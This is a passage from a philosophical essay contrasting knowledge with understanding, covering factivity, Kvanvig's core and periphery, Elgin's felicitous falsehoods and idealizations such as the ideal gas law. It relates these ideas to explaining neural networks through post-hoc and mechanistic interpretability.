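# Knowledge and Understanding as Aims of Inquiry, and What Their Difference Means for Explaining AI Models

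## What is the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding it?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and other aims of inquiry, such as understanding. Knowledge and understanding usually occur together. A firefighter who has carefully inspected a burnt-out house knows that faulty wiring started the fire and also understands why the house burned. But someone can know a lot about a subject without understanding much of it. *Understanding in Epistemology*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the familiar example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but seems to understand very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything.

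For most of the modern period, philosophers wrote about knowledge rather than understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) dates the revival of interest in understanding to the end of the twentieth century and traces the idea back to the Greeks. Translators usually render the Greek word *episteme* as "knowledge", but for Plato and Aristotle it meant something closer to a systematic grasp of things and their causes. Several scholars of ancient philosophy now think "understanding" is the better translation.

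A person can know something only if it is true, but philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand something through an account that is partly false. The dispute matters in practice because researchers nearly always explain the behaviour of AI models with accounts that are simplified and partly wrong.

### Knowing that something is so

The traditional analysis of knowledge has three parts. If Anna knows that there is coffee in her cup, then there is coffee in the cup (truth), she believes there is (belief), and she has good grounds for believing it, such as having just looked (justification). Philosophers call a mental state *factive* when a person can be in it only if what it represents is true. Knowing is factive, but believing is not. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* gives the example of the Titanic. Nobody can know that it sank in 1912 unless it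 did, though anyone can believe that it sank then whether or not it did.

Truth, belief and good grounds turn out not to be enough. A woman glances at a clock on the wall, reads two o'clock, and comes to believe that it is two o'clock. She is right. She has good grounds too, since clocks on walls mostly show the right time. But this clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and had she looked up at ten past two she would have read the same time and been wrong. Most philosophers deny that she knows what time it is. Bertrand Russell described the clock in 1948; cases of this shape now bear the name of Edmund Gettier, whose paper of 1963 made them a standard problem. Knowledge that something is so is therefore a true belief that someone holds on good grounds and that is not true merely by luck. (Whether luck also spoils understanding is a separate argument.)

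### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

*Types of understanding* (Baumberger 2011) sorts uses of the word "understand" by their grammar. Someone can understand *that* the train leaves in an hour, which in his view is simply knowing it. Someone can also understand *why* the global mean temperature has risen. In a third use, the verb is followed by a noun that names a whole subject, as when someone understands global warming. Other uses, such as saying "I understand that you are angry" to be tactful, are not relevant here.

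Understanding why something is so means grasping the reason or cause of one particular fact or event. Understanding a subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, means grasping how its parts depend on one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Grimm suggests that what is understood in this second case is like a "system or structure" with interdependent parts. Machines, presidencies and climates all fit this description. A person can understand why one thing happened without understanding much about the wider subject. A driver may understand why her car won't start this morning (she left the headlights on) but have very little idea of how a car works.

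Both kinds of understanding concern connections, which separates them from knowledge of single facts. I can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand even a spilled cup of coffee, I have to connect it with something else, such as the knee that jostled the table.

Understanding also comes in degrees. People often compare one another's understanding, for instance when deciding whom to ask for advice, even when everyone involved holds some false beliefs about the subject. Knowledge of a single fact doesn't seem to work this way. If two people both know that the shop is shut, neither of them knows it better than the other. But Baumberger concedes that knowing *why* something happened also seems to come in degrees, since one person may know only the cause while another knows a great deal about how it worked. So the fact that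 understanding comes in degrees does not by itself prove that it differs from knowledge.

### What grasping is

The remaining difference is the hardest to define. Philosophers say that a person who understands *grasps* an explanation, while a person who merely knows it only believes it (truly, and on good grounds). "Grasp" is a metaphor, and defining it as the feeling of things falling into place is unreliable, because a bad explanation, such as a conspiracy theory, can produce that feeling and a good one can fail to. Carl Hempel, whose work dominated the philosophy of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, distrusted talk of understanding for this reason. People also misjudge their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when we are badly wrong.

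Most recent accounts therefore drop the feeling and define grasping by what a person can do. Baumberger, adapting a proposal by Alison Hills, lists three abilities. For example, the global mean temperature has risen mainly because the concentration of greenhouse gases has risen. Someone who understands why the temperature has risen can, first, follow and give an explanation that shows how it depends on the gases. Second, she can infer from the rise in concentration that the temperature has probably risen. Third, she can handle similar cases, such as saying what would have happened if the concentration had risen by half as much, or working out what concentration would account for a different temperature.

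That last ability matters most. A *what-if question* is a question about what would have happened if some factor had been different. Grasping an account means being able to use it, above all to work out what would change if something in it were different. Grimm compares what a person grasps to a diagram of points and arrows in which a change at one point causes changes further down the line. The person must not only agree that the diagram is accurate but also be able to imagine changing a point and follow the consequences. A good mechanic does this when she predicts what a blocked fuel line will do to an engine she has never seen before.

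Sceptics reply that none of this is peculiar to understanding. The philosopher Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. I know that the traffic light is red, for example, only if I would have got the colour right had it been green. Kareem Khalifa makes a similar objection and calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". They have a point about abilities in general, but noticing that a light has changed takes much less ability than working out, without the engine in front of you, what a change in one part would do to the rest. The student with the memorised textbook lacks this second ability.

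### The litmus paper

Skow (2018), in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, argues that a person can know why something happened and still not understand why. He is arguing against the common idea that an explanation is whatever produces understanding. In his counterexample, someone dips a strip of litmus paper, a dyed paper used to test for acid, into acid, and it turns red. An onlooker can know why it turned red (because of the acid) without understanding why. On Skow's view, she also needs to appreciate how or why acid turns the paper red.

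The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains two replies. Grimm objects that Skow's demand would rule out most everyday understanding. When chopping onions makes my eyes water, I seem to understand perfectly well why, even though I know nothing about the chemistry that links onions to tears. Paulina Sliwa replies more mildly that the onlooker does understand why the paper turned red, though perhaps not a lot.

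Baumberger considers this milder reply using his own example, in which a reliable climate scientist tells you that greenhouse gases are the main cause of global warming, but you have no idea how a gas could cause warming. He denies that you have even minimal understanding. If you have only the expert's word, you can't say what a larger or smaller rise in the gases would have done, and he argues that even minimal understanding requires some ability of this kind.

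The what-if test gives a more mixed result for the litmus paper than either side suggests. The onlooker can say only that the strip would not have turned red if nobody had dipped it in acid. She probably cannot say whether an alkali would turn it blue again, or whether paper with a different dye would also have turned red. A chemist could answer all of these questions and many more. So it seems natural to grant the onlooker a little understanding and the chemist much more, which is roughly Sliwa's position. Hannon takes a harder case from Duncan Pritchard, in which a young child asks why his house burned down and his father tells him that it was faulty wiring. The child now knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and he probably could not answer any what-if question except by repeating his father's words. He understands almost nothing, if anything, about why the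 house burned down.

### The map and the city

Philosophers disagree about what a person grasps when they understand something. Hempel's answer was in effect a set of logical relations between sentences. To explain why a metal bar rusted, one states the conditions (the air was moist and the bar was iron) and a law that connects moisture with rust, then derives the sentence that says the bar rusted. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim observed that on this account everything happens inside our body of beliefs. The rival answer is that the person grasps how the rust depends on the moisture, and that this dependence exists in the world whatever anyone thinks about it.

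John Greco gives both beliefs and the world a place in understanding by distinguishing its *object*, the thing understood, from its *vehicle*, the representation through which a person understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a map of Midtown Manhattan. Someone who studies the map comes to grasp how the streets and landmarks lie in relation to one another, so she understands Midtown by means of the map. If she studied the map's fonts and colours instead, the object of her study would be the map rather than the city.

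Theories are vehicles in the same way, and people easily confuse understanding a theory with understanding what it is about. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. As Baumberger points out, a historian can understand phlogiston theory well, but nobody can use it to understand combustion, because phlogiston does not exist.

The distinction matters because the vehicle can contain an error without its user being wrong about the object. Visitors who use a map with yellow avenues don't conclude that the avenues themselves are yellow. If the map shows a crooked street as straight, a pedestrian looking for a museum will come to no harm, but a surveyor could be misled. A falsehood in a representation therefore doesn't show by itself that the user misunderstands the thing represented. Philosophers who hold that understanding requires truth rely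 on this point when they discuss idealizations, the deliberate distortions that scientists build into their models.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Reductionists hold that it is. Hannon traces their view to Aristotle, for whom understanding why something is so meant knowing its cause, and lists Grimm, Christoph Kelp, Khalifa and Sliwa among its present defenders. Understanding seems to require the same things as knowledge: a representation that the person accepts, reasons in its favour, and some fit with the facts. If that is right, philosophers who have theories of knowledge and explanation don't need a separate theory of understanding, which is part of the view's appeal.

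Members of this camp disagree about which knowledge understanding requires. Khalifa holds that to understand is to know a correct explanation. Kelp requires enough knowledge to make it at least highly likely that the person would give a well-founded explanation. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, argues that understanding is much like knowledge: it requires truth and is absent in Gettier cases. But the philosopher Morita notes that the knowledge of causes Grimm has in mind in later work is not knowledge of a proposition, and that it involves grasping.

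Sliwa goes furthest, arguing in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. In later work she adds that a person must have enough knowledge. How much she has depends on which possibilities she can recognise and rule out, and how much is enough depends on the context. Suppose Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Both now know this, but Mary also knows several ways in which farming could be cruel and which of them actually occur. On Sliwa's account, Mary's better understanding consists only in this greater knowledge of the reason. Sliwa also appeals to ordinary speech, in which "I understand why the bridge fell, but I don't know why it fell" sounds like a contradiction.

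Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, attacks both parts of this. He argues that to rule out the possibilities that matter in a context, Mary must know enough about the context to tell which ones matter. By Sliwa's own account, that knowledge means ruling out further possibilities in a further context, and so on without end. A reductionist could resist the first step, because people often respond to the relevant possibilities without knowing anything about what makes them relevant. Palmira thinks the bridge sentence sounds wrong because speakers mistakenly take for granted that knowing why and understanding why are the same. That explains the evidence, but it requires ordinary speakers to be wrong about two of their most common words.

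Opponents of the reduction include Linda Zagzebski, Jonathan Kvanvig, Catherine Elgin, Pritchard and Hills, whose reasons are quite different. Pritchard and Hills both rely on cases like that of the child and the faulty wiring, in which someone knows the cause but doesn't understand. Hills adds that understanding involves control over an explanation, which is an ability, and that nobody acquires an ability just by learning more facts. Zagzebski holds that a person who understands something can tell by reflection that she does and can give her reasons, which a person who knows something sometimes cannot do. Kvanvig holds that understanding is mainly about how someone fits pieces of information together, while knowledge is mainly about a non-accidental link between mind and world. Elgin argues that science gives us understanding through representations that are not true.

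Only some of these reasons bear on whether understanding requires truth. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, it must require truth, because all knowledge does. But Pritchard and Hills deny that understanding is knowledge and still hold that it requires truth. A philosopher who wants to argue that partly false accounts can provide understanding therefore has to reject the view that understanding is knowledge, and then argue separately for the role of falsehood.

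### Why AI models raise the question

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. What it does depends on the numbers used in those steps, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Programmers write the rules that an ordinary program follows, but the developers of a neural network write a training procedure instead. The procedure runs the network on a great many examples, repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. No one chooses the individual weights or writes down the rule that the finished network follows.

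The network's developers are thus somewhat like the student who memorised the textbook. They can look up every weight. They can also test the network and know, on excellent grounds, that it labels most photographs correctly or declines most requests of a certain type. They may even know that it declined a particular request because of a single word, since it complied when they deleted that word. Skow's onlooker knows about as much about the litmus paper. But the developers may be unable to say how the word led to the refusal, or what other words would have done the same, without running the network again.

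Interpretability is research into making the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. It has two main families. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced from outside a finished model, often by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. For example, a bank that uses a network to decide on loans might look for a short list of rules that reproduces most of the network's decisions. *Mechanistic interpretability* explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Among other things, researchers look for *circuits*, small sets of a network's internal parts that are said to carry out one task. In Greco's terms, the list of rules and the diagram of a circuit are both vehicles, and the network is the object. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model actually computes. The bank's list of rules could predict nearly every loan decision without resembling anything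 that happens inside the network.

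## Why does one false claim defeat knowledge but not always understanding?

Suppose a textbook chapter makes twenty claims about the climate. If even one is false, a reader can't know that the whole chapter is true. Long accounts rarely meet this standard. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the whole chapter to have a 95% chance of being true, each claim would need a chance of about 99.7%. The claims in a real chapter usually support one another, so 36% may be too low, but adding a claim never makes the whole more likely to be true.

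An error does much less damage to the reader's knowledge of the individual claims. On the same figures, there is a 92% chance that at most two of the twenty claims are false, and she may well know most of the others. If a claim is false, she can't know that claim or the chapter as a whole, but this doesn't affect her knowledge of the other claims, except any she inferred from the false one.

Understanding a subject depends on how the claims about it connect. Elgin (1999) calls it "a matter of how commitments mesh" in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*. A false claim on which many others depend therefore harms understanding more than one on which nothing depends, even though each is only one false claim in twenty.

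### Two pupils explain the seasons

The Earth's axis is tilted 23.4° and points the same way throughout the Earth's orbit. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, so the Sun climbs higher there and stays up longer. In December the northern hemisphere leans away. Ben has learned all this but misremembers the tilt as 20°. Clara remembers the tilt correctly but thinks summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Suppose each gets nineteen out of twenty claims right.

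Ben's mistake gives him some wrong numbers. At latitude 50° north, the noon sun stands 40° above the horizon at the equinoxes. You add the tilt to get its height at the June solstice, 63.4°, and subtract the tilt to get its height at the December solstice, 16.6°. Ben gets 60° and 20°, so he is wrong by 3.4° each time. But he can answer the main what-if questions. He knows that the seasons would almost disappear if the axis stood upright, and that summers would be hotter and winters colder if it leaned further. He also knows that Australia has its summer in December.

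Clara gets Australia's seasons wrong, because if distance from the Sun caused the seasons, the whole planet would have summer at the same time. (The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter.) She would also expect a perfectly circular orbit to end the seasons, though it would hardly change them, and she can't explain why summer days are longer. Her figure for the tilt is more accurate than Ben's, but she doesn't use it to explain the seasons.

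So Ben understands the seasons much better than Clara, although they have made the same number of mistakes. His mistake could still matter. He would put the Arctic Circle at 70° north instead of 66.6°, so he would wrongly tell a visitor to Kiruna, a Swedish town at almost 68°, that the sun sets there at midsummer. An architect designing a roof to shade a south-facing window in June also needs a better figure than Ben's.

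### Core and periphery

Jonathan Kvanvig's account of understanding fits these two pupils well. He holds that a person understands a subject only if all her central beliefs about it are true, along with most of her peripheral ones. The *core* of an account is the set of claims its main explanation depends on, and the *periphery* is the set of claims that could be false without undermining that explanation. Rancourt (2014), in *Better understanding through falsehood*, gives the example of Sally, an expert on the circulatory system of bats who is wrong about one minor detail. It would be absurd to say that she doesn't understand the subject. On Kvanvig's view, though, her understanding consists of the truths she grasps, so her false belief isn't part of it. Rancourt compares such errors to microscopic bumps on a flat table, which don't stop it from being flat but don't help make it flat either.

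It then matters which beliefs are central, but Kvanvig says little about this. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, proposes that a belief is central if being wrong about it would badly damage the person's reliability in predicting or reasoning about the subject. Someone who thinks that the socialist realist movement in Russian art began in 1931 rather than 1932 can still reason well about modern Russian history. Someone who learns that a relative in prison for murder is innocent has to revise many beliefs about the relative's character and motives. Gordon suggests that the difference is how many other beliefs depend on the mistaken one.

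Clara's belief about distance is central by this test. But Ben's belief about the tilt shows that the test works better for errors than for claims. If he had remembered 80° instead of 20°, he would expect the sun never to set on London in midsummer. Both beliefs are about the tilt, and only the size of the error differs. The purpose matters too, as the architect's roof shows. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, report that in Daniel Wilkenfeld's version of the view, practical considerations determine which beliefs are central.

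The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty. If one false central belief is enough to remove understanding, then someone who is wrong about one central matter in a very large subject, but right about everything peripheral, doesn't understand the subject at all. We would normally say that she does understand it, but less well than she could.

### The argument from scientific progress

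Catherine Elgin uses this difficulty to argue that even the core may be false. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), she says that a truth requirement is too restrictive and fits neither how people ascribe understanding nor contemporary science. One of her examples is Copernicus, who claimed in 1543 that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle. Kepler later replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers eventually gave up the idea of an absolute space in which the Sun could stand still. Copernicus's central claim was therefore false, but his theory was still a great advance in understanding over Ptolemy's, which placed a stationary Earth at the centre. She makes the same point about a child who believes that humans descended from apes. In Elgin's view, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child still has a better grasp of evolution than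 someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. If Kvanvig is right, neither Copernicus nor the child understands the subject at all.

One could reply that we call these cases "understanding" only as a courtesy, because they led to something better. Rancourt points out that in 2007 Elgin herself left this possibility open for superseded theories. Gordon rejects it, arguing that Copernicus's intellectual gain was real and that anyone who calls it honorary must explain why.

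Copernicus could now explain why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards against the stars for some weeks. On his theory, this happens because the Earth is overtaking Mars, so an observer on the Sun would never see Mars turn back. But as Schuster (2020) explains in *Copernicus I*, Copernicus could not say convincingly what moves the Earth or why we don't feel it moving. According to Schuster, his theory won no more than about ten followers in the fifty years after 1543.

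Gordon replies by narrowing the subject. She says that Copernicus did not understand the cosmos, and nor does anyone today, since physicists think that about 70% of it is dark energy, which nobody understands. But he did understand how the Earth and the Sun are related, and the Sun's absolute position is not central to that subject. Nor is his use of circular orbits, because the explanation of Mars's backward motion works equally well with ellipses, and the Earth's real orbit is very nearly circular. So the part of Copernicus's theory that explained this motion was mostly true, which makes him a weaker example for Elgin. But if we may always narrow the subject until it excludes the errors, no example could ever count against the truth requirement.

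The phlogiston theory is a harder case, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers argue that such false theories can still yield genuine understanding. Instead of requiring a theory to be true, they would require it to be effective, meaning that it leads to correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful research. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar by saying that the air in the jar could absorb only so much phlogiston, so they could predict that the candle would burn longer in a bigger jar. They also held that charcoal is rich in phlogiston, which explained why heating it with the powdery residue of a burnt metal restores the metal. Both explanations lead to correct predictions. But if burning releases phlogiston, a metal should get lighter when it burns, and it actually gets heavier because it takes up oxygen.

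Baumberger's verdict that nobody can use phlogiston theory to understand combustion therefore looks too strong if we test understanding by what-if questions, since the chemists could answer some of those questions about combustion but not others. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, mentions another reply, which Kareem Khalifa discusses in connection with phlogiston. The reply is that such a theory may give people only a practical understanding of how to conduct experiments, or a forerunner of real understanding. The first suggestion seems to give the chemists too little credit, because they could predict what would happen in a jar nobody had yet tried. The second is more plausible, since they had the direction of the exchange between the metal and the air backwards.

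### Can a false belief make understanding better?

Elgin's examples show at most that someone can understand a topic even when their central beliefs about it are false. Rancourt goes further and argues that gaining a false belief can increase a person's understanding. He measures understanding as teachers and employers do, by how well someone reasons about a topic and answers new questions about it.

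Rancourt compares two students with the same mathematical ability. One has learned general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which Rancourt assumes for the sake of argument to be exactly true. The other has learned Newton's mechanics and wrongly believes it is exactly true. Both try to work out how the planets move. The student of relativity spends hours on Einstein's equations but can't derive a single orbit, because the equations are extremely hard to solve. The student of Newton derives approximately correct orbits for several bodies and can go on to answer further questions. She has fewer true beliefs and more false ones, but she understands the motion of the planets better. Rancourt grants that this advantage is limited to that topic. The student of relativity would better understand the fundamental laws of nature.

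He also argues that a true belief can make understanding worse. Someone who knows the basic facts about President Kennedy's assassination learns that Kennedy's brain later went missing. She now suspects a cover-up and no longer knows which details matter. There is strong evidence that the president's brother Robert took the brain so it could be buried. Until she learns this, she will reason less well about the assassination than she did before.

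One could object that the student of Newton understands because she also believes something true, that Newton's laws are accurate enough for practical purposes. Rancourt answers that this belief plays no part in her reasoning, since her calculations start from Newton's laws, which she takes to be exact. That describes her thinking fairly. But when Rancourt ranks states of understanding, he puts a person who knows that a useful falsehood is false above one who believes it. So the student needs Newton's equations, but she doesn't need to believe that they are exact. Rancourt's example shows convincingly that true beliefs are of little help to someone who can't use them. It is less clear that the false belief, rather than the equations, improved the student's understanding.

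### Is it enough to know most of the parts?

Philosophers who think that understanding is a kind of knowledge can accept much of this. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, defines the best possible understanding of something as complete and perfectly connected knowledge of it. Knowledge is well connected when a person's reasons for her beliefs reflect how the facts explain and support one another. A person's understanding is better the closer it comes to this ideal. Whether we say outright that someone "understands" depends on context. Teachers discussing test results may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but a committee hiring a biology professor would not say this about her.

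On this view, one false claim doesn't remove understanding, because the reader of the climate chapter may still know eighteen or nineteen of its twenty claims and how they fit together. Elgin's argument from progress is then much weaker. She assumes that people who treat understanding as knowledge can recognise progress only when the new theory is true. Kelp replies that moving from one false theory to another can still bring people closer to full knowledge of the phenomenon. This reply requires him to give up a simpler and stronger view, on which a person has no understanding of a subject unless all her beliefs about it amount to knowledge, or unless she knows that her theory is true.

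Kelp admits that he has done very little to explain how to measure how close someone is to full knowledge. He denies that counting known propositions is enough, since understanding can be broad or deep. His one precise rule says that one person understands better than another if she knows more, and if her beliefs and the connections in her knowledge include all of the other's. This rule can't settle the disputed cases, because Copernicus and Ptolemy contradicted each other, as do Ben and Clara, so neither person's beliefs include all of the other's. Kelp could say that Ben is closer to full knowledge because he knows what the seasons depend on, and that this counts for more than the exact tilt. That seems right, but then the place of an error matters on Kelp's account just as it does on Kvanvig's. Kelp has shown that a theory of understanding as knowledge can allow for error, but he hasn't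 yet shown how to tell a serious error from a slight one.

### The truths inside a false theory

Ross defends the strictest form of the truth requirement. He accepts that Elgin's eight-year-old improves her understanding when she comes to believe that humans descended from apes. But along with this false belief she picks up several true ones, such as that humans have non-human ancestors and came about through gradual change. Ross argues that her understanding consists only of these truths.

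Ross gives two arguments. In the first, two children both believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who thinks it was gradual clearly understands evolution better, though both hold the same false belief, so understanding seems to vary with the truths a person believes. In the second, two children share all the relevant truths, but one also comes to believe that humans descended from apes, without learning anything else that is true. It is hard to see how this improves her understanding. Ross treats Ptolemaic astronomy in the same way. People who gave up myths for Ptolemy's system learned that many heavenly bodies have regular orbits and that gods do not push them around.

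Ross concedes that a person may have needed the falsehood to reach the truth. For example, a stranger from Espoo, a Finnish city next to Helsinki, tells a bartender in London that he is from Helsinki. The bartender believes something false, but he also learns that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. If the stranger had said "Espoo", the bartender would probably have learned less. Ross leaves open whether a false belief can directly reduce a person's understanding, though he suspects that it does so only by keeping the person from believing some truth.

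His second argument works less well for the student of Newton. Without Newton's laws, she would still have the true conclusions she had already drawn about a few planets, but she couldn't work out the orbit of a new one. Ross, following Paulina Sliwa, distinguishes the capacity to understand from actual understanding. On his view, a false belief that lets someone infer a truth gives her only the capacity, and her understanding grows when she draws the inference. But if grasping an account means being able to use it, the student's ability to work out a new orbit is already part of her understanding, and that ability comes from her false theory.

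Ross could answer that the true belief that Newton's laws are very nearly right for most of the planets' motion would supply the same ability. Even phlogiston theory contains some truths, such as that a burning metal exchanges something with the air and that heating the residue with charcoal reverses the change. But we can separate these truths from the rest of the theory because we know about oxygen, and a chemist in 1760 could not have done so. If Ross is right about what the chemists understood, they could not have told at the time how much of their apparent understanding was real.

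### Understanding and coherent fantasy

Carter and Gordon first consider what would follow if understanding did not require truth at all. A coherent made-up story would then count as understanding, however far it was from the facts. Two people could understand a subject equally well even if each denied everything the other believed about it. It would also be hard to explain why we take back claims that someone understands a subject. If we find out that a man learned quantum mechanics from textbooks full of false information, we stop saying that he understands it, even though his beliefs may be as coherent as before.

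Elgin requires more than coherence for understanding. Her definition, which she repeats in *Models in Scientific Understanding* (Elgin 2018), requires the network of commitments to be "grounded in fact" and "duly responsive to evidence". Kelp doubts that this is enough. He says that in Elgin's earlier work, grounding comes down to agreement with what a person already believed. He imagines a brain in a vat whose experiences and beliefs have always matched those of a careful political scientist. Its beliefs are as coherent as the scientist's and agree as well with its earlier ones, but the political events it believes in never happened. If Elgin means something stronger by grounding, she needs to explain how a theory with a false core can have it.

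What-if questions give her a partial answer. Clara's account of the seasons is coherent, but a question about the weather in Sydney at Christmas shows that it is wrong. Someone who had invented a whole system of astronomy would get most new questions wrong, whereas Copernicus got many of them right. So even when the core of an account is false, the truth of its answers can separate understanding from fantasy. Rancourt accepts that truth matters in this way, although he rejects the truth requirement. For him, understanding is an ability to find the truth, and false beliefs can help only at the intermediate steps.

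Carter and Gordon concede that requiring every belief to be true would deny understanding to experts with a single minor error, so they adopt Kvanvig's middle position and leave it to others to say what makes a belief central. They also apply that position to understanding a false theory, as distinct from using one to understand the planets. They say a student can understand Ptolemy's system only if she takes it to be false, because she then holds true beliefs about what Ptolemy claimed. On their view, a student who masters every detail but believes the system is true does not understand it. This would imply that Ptolemy did not understand his own theory, which is a good reason to doubt this part of their view.

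## Can a claim known to be false help us understand?

Clara would have dropped her claim about the seasons, and the phlogiston chemists theirs about burning, if someone had convinced them that the claims were false. By contrast, a physicist who calculates the pressure in a gas cylinder as if the molecules had no size already knows that they do have a size, and she will keep using the assumption.

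Her assumption is an idealization rather than a mistake. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik describes idealizations as assumptions that scientists make without regard for whether they are true, often knowing that they are false. The same claim can be a mistake in one context and an idealization in another. Physicists have refuted the claim that electrons follow fixed orbits, but they still assume it in a theory that explains some odd behaviour of electrons in a magnetic field. Other idealizations were never mistakes. Many biologists assume in their calculations that a population of animals is infinite, though no biologist has ever believed it.

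Idealizing is also more than leaving things out. As Elgin (2022) points out in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, every representation omits something, and a street map without trees on it isn't false. But a biologist who assumes that a population is infinite gives it a size it doesn't have.

Kvanvig allows for false beliefs at the periphery, but this doesn't obviously cover idealizations, because scientists often start their explanations from them. Anyone who thinks understanding requires truth therefore has to explain what role these falsehoods play in those explanations.

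### One mole of carbon dioxide

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature measured from absolute zero, n the amount of gas in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules) and R a constant. If you squeeze a gas into half the space at the same temperature, the law predicts that its pressure will double.

Scientists can reach the law by experiment or derive it from a simple picture of particles hitting the walls of a container, as Nawar (2019) outlines in *Veritism refuted*. Suppose one particle of mass m flies back and forth at speed v in a box of length L and volume V. Each time it bounces off the right-hand wall, its momentum changes by 2mv. It returns after 2L/v, so it pushes on the wall with an average force of mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall gives the particle's share of the pressure, mv²/V. The total pressure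 P is the sum of all the particles' shares. Since the average of mv² is proportional to the temperature, PV is proportional to the number of particles times the temperature, which is the law.

Two false assumptions about molecules make this derivation easy. The first is that they take up no room, so a particle can travel the whole length of the box. The second is that they don't attract one another, so a particle keeps a constant speed between the walls.

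In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for both. For one mole, his equation is P = RT/(V − b) − a/V². The constant b accounts for the volume of the molecules, which leaves them less space to move in and so raises the pressure. The constant a accounts for their attraction to each other, which holds them back as they approach the wall and so lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·litre² per mole² and b is about 0.0427 litres per mole. (One bar is roughly atmospheric pressure.) With these constants, the two equations give the following pressures in bars.

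| One mole of carbon dioxide | Ideal gas law | Correction for size | Correction for attraction | Van der Waals | Error of the ideal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres, 300 K | 0.998 | +0.002 | −0.006 | 0.994 | 0.4% too high |
| 0.5 litres, 300 K | 49.9 | +4.7 | −14.6 | 40.0 | 25% too high |
| 0.5 litres, 1,000 K | 166.3 | +15.5 | −14.6 | 167.2 | 0.6% too low |

At room temperature (300 K is 27 °C), the ideal law is very accurate for the thin gas and poor for the compressed one. Its answers to what-if questions follow the same pattern. It predicts that halving the volume doubles the pressure. On van der Waals's equation, the pressure nearly doubles if you start from 25 litres, but rises by only about 55% if you start from half a litre. If you squeeze the gas further, it turns into a liquid, which would never happen if its particles didn't attract one another. Van der Waals's equation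 is itself an idealization, as Elgin insists, so the last column shows how far the ideal law is from a better model rather than from the gas itself.

Potochnik usefully distinguishes the law from the assumptions behind it. The law is approximately true of thin gases, but the assumption that molecules have no size isn't approximately true of anything.

### The gas as a paint sample

Elgin calls representations like this *felicitous falsehoods*. They misrepresent their subject in a way that reveals features of it that would otherwise be hard to see. In her book *True Enough* (2017), she argues that they are central parts of the understanding that science provides, not merely aids to thinking.

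She explains how they work by comparing them to samples. A card in a paint shop shows you a colour by having that colour. It also has a shape and a weight, but you ignore these because the paint doesn't share them. The card *exemplifies* the colour, meaning it both has the colour and refers to it. In the same way, the ideal gas exemplifies a relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Someone using the model reasons about the imaginary gas, then applies the result to the real one, which they treat as an ideal gas with some distortions. If the result holds up, they have also learned that the attraction between the real gas's molecules is negligible at the precision they need.

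Elgin requires such a claim only to be "true enough", meaning close enough to the truth for the purpose. As de Regt (2018) remarks in his review of *True Enough*, this raises the question "true enough for what?" An error of 0.4% is acceptable to a teacher showing a class how pressure depends on volume, but an engineer deciding how much carbon dioxide a half-litre cylinder can hold shouldn't accept an error of 25%. Whether a claim is acceptable also depends on its role. Potochnik, explaining Elgin's view, notes that a scientist may assume that particles have no size when deriving the law, but may not assert this as part of a theory of what gases are made of.

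Elgin argues that a simpler equation is sometimes better than a more accurate one, even when both are available. The virial equation, for example, describes gases more accurately than the ideal gas law by adding a series of correction terms to it. When the corrections are tiny, she argues, including them does harm. She appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that a speaker shouldn't give more information than the listener needs. A listener who gets the extra terms will naturally suppose that they matter.

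Elgin also argues that details hide patterns. When water drips from a tap, the drop narrows to a thread and breaks off. Physicists can treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and leave out gravity, which shows why different liquids have the same shape at that moment. If we could instead calculate every drip in full, with the exact nozzle, surface and pull of gravity at each instant, Elgin says we would have a separate account of each drip and might never notice that they had anything in common. So she rejects the idea that idealizations are crutches for limited minds. She says nobody thinks of calculus as a crutch, although we couldn't do much physics without it.

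The drops example shows convincingly that too much detail can get in the way of understanding. It is less clear that the example shows the value of falsehood, because a physicist could justify ignoring gravity by saying, truly, that it hardly affects the drop's shape at the breaking point.

### Difference-makers

Michael Strevens argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He therefore can't accept falsehoods as readily as Elgin does, and he has to show how an explanation that contains an idealization can still be correct.

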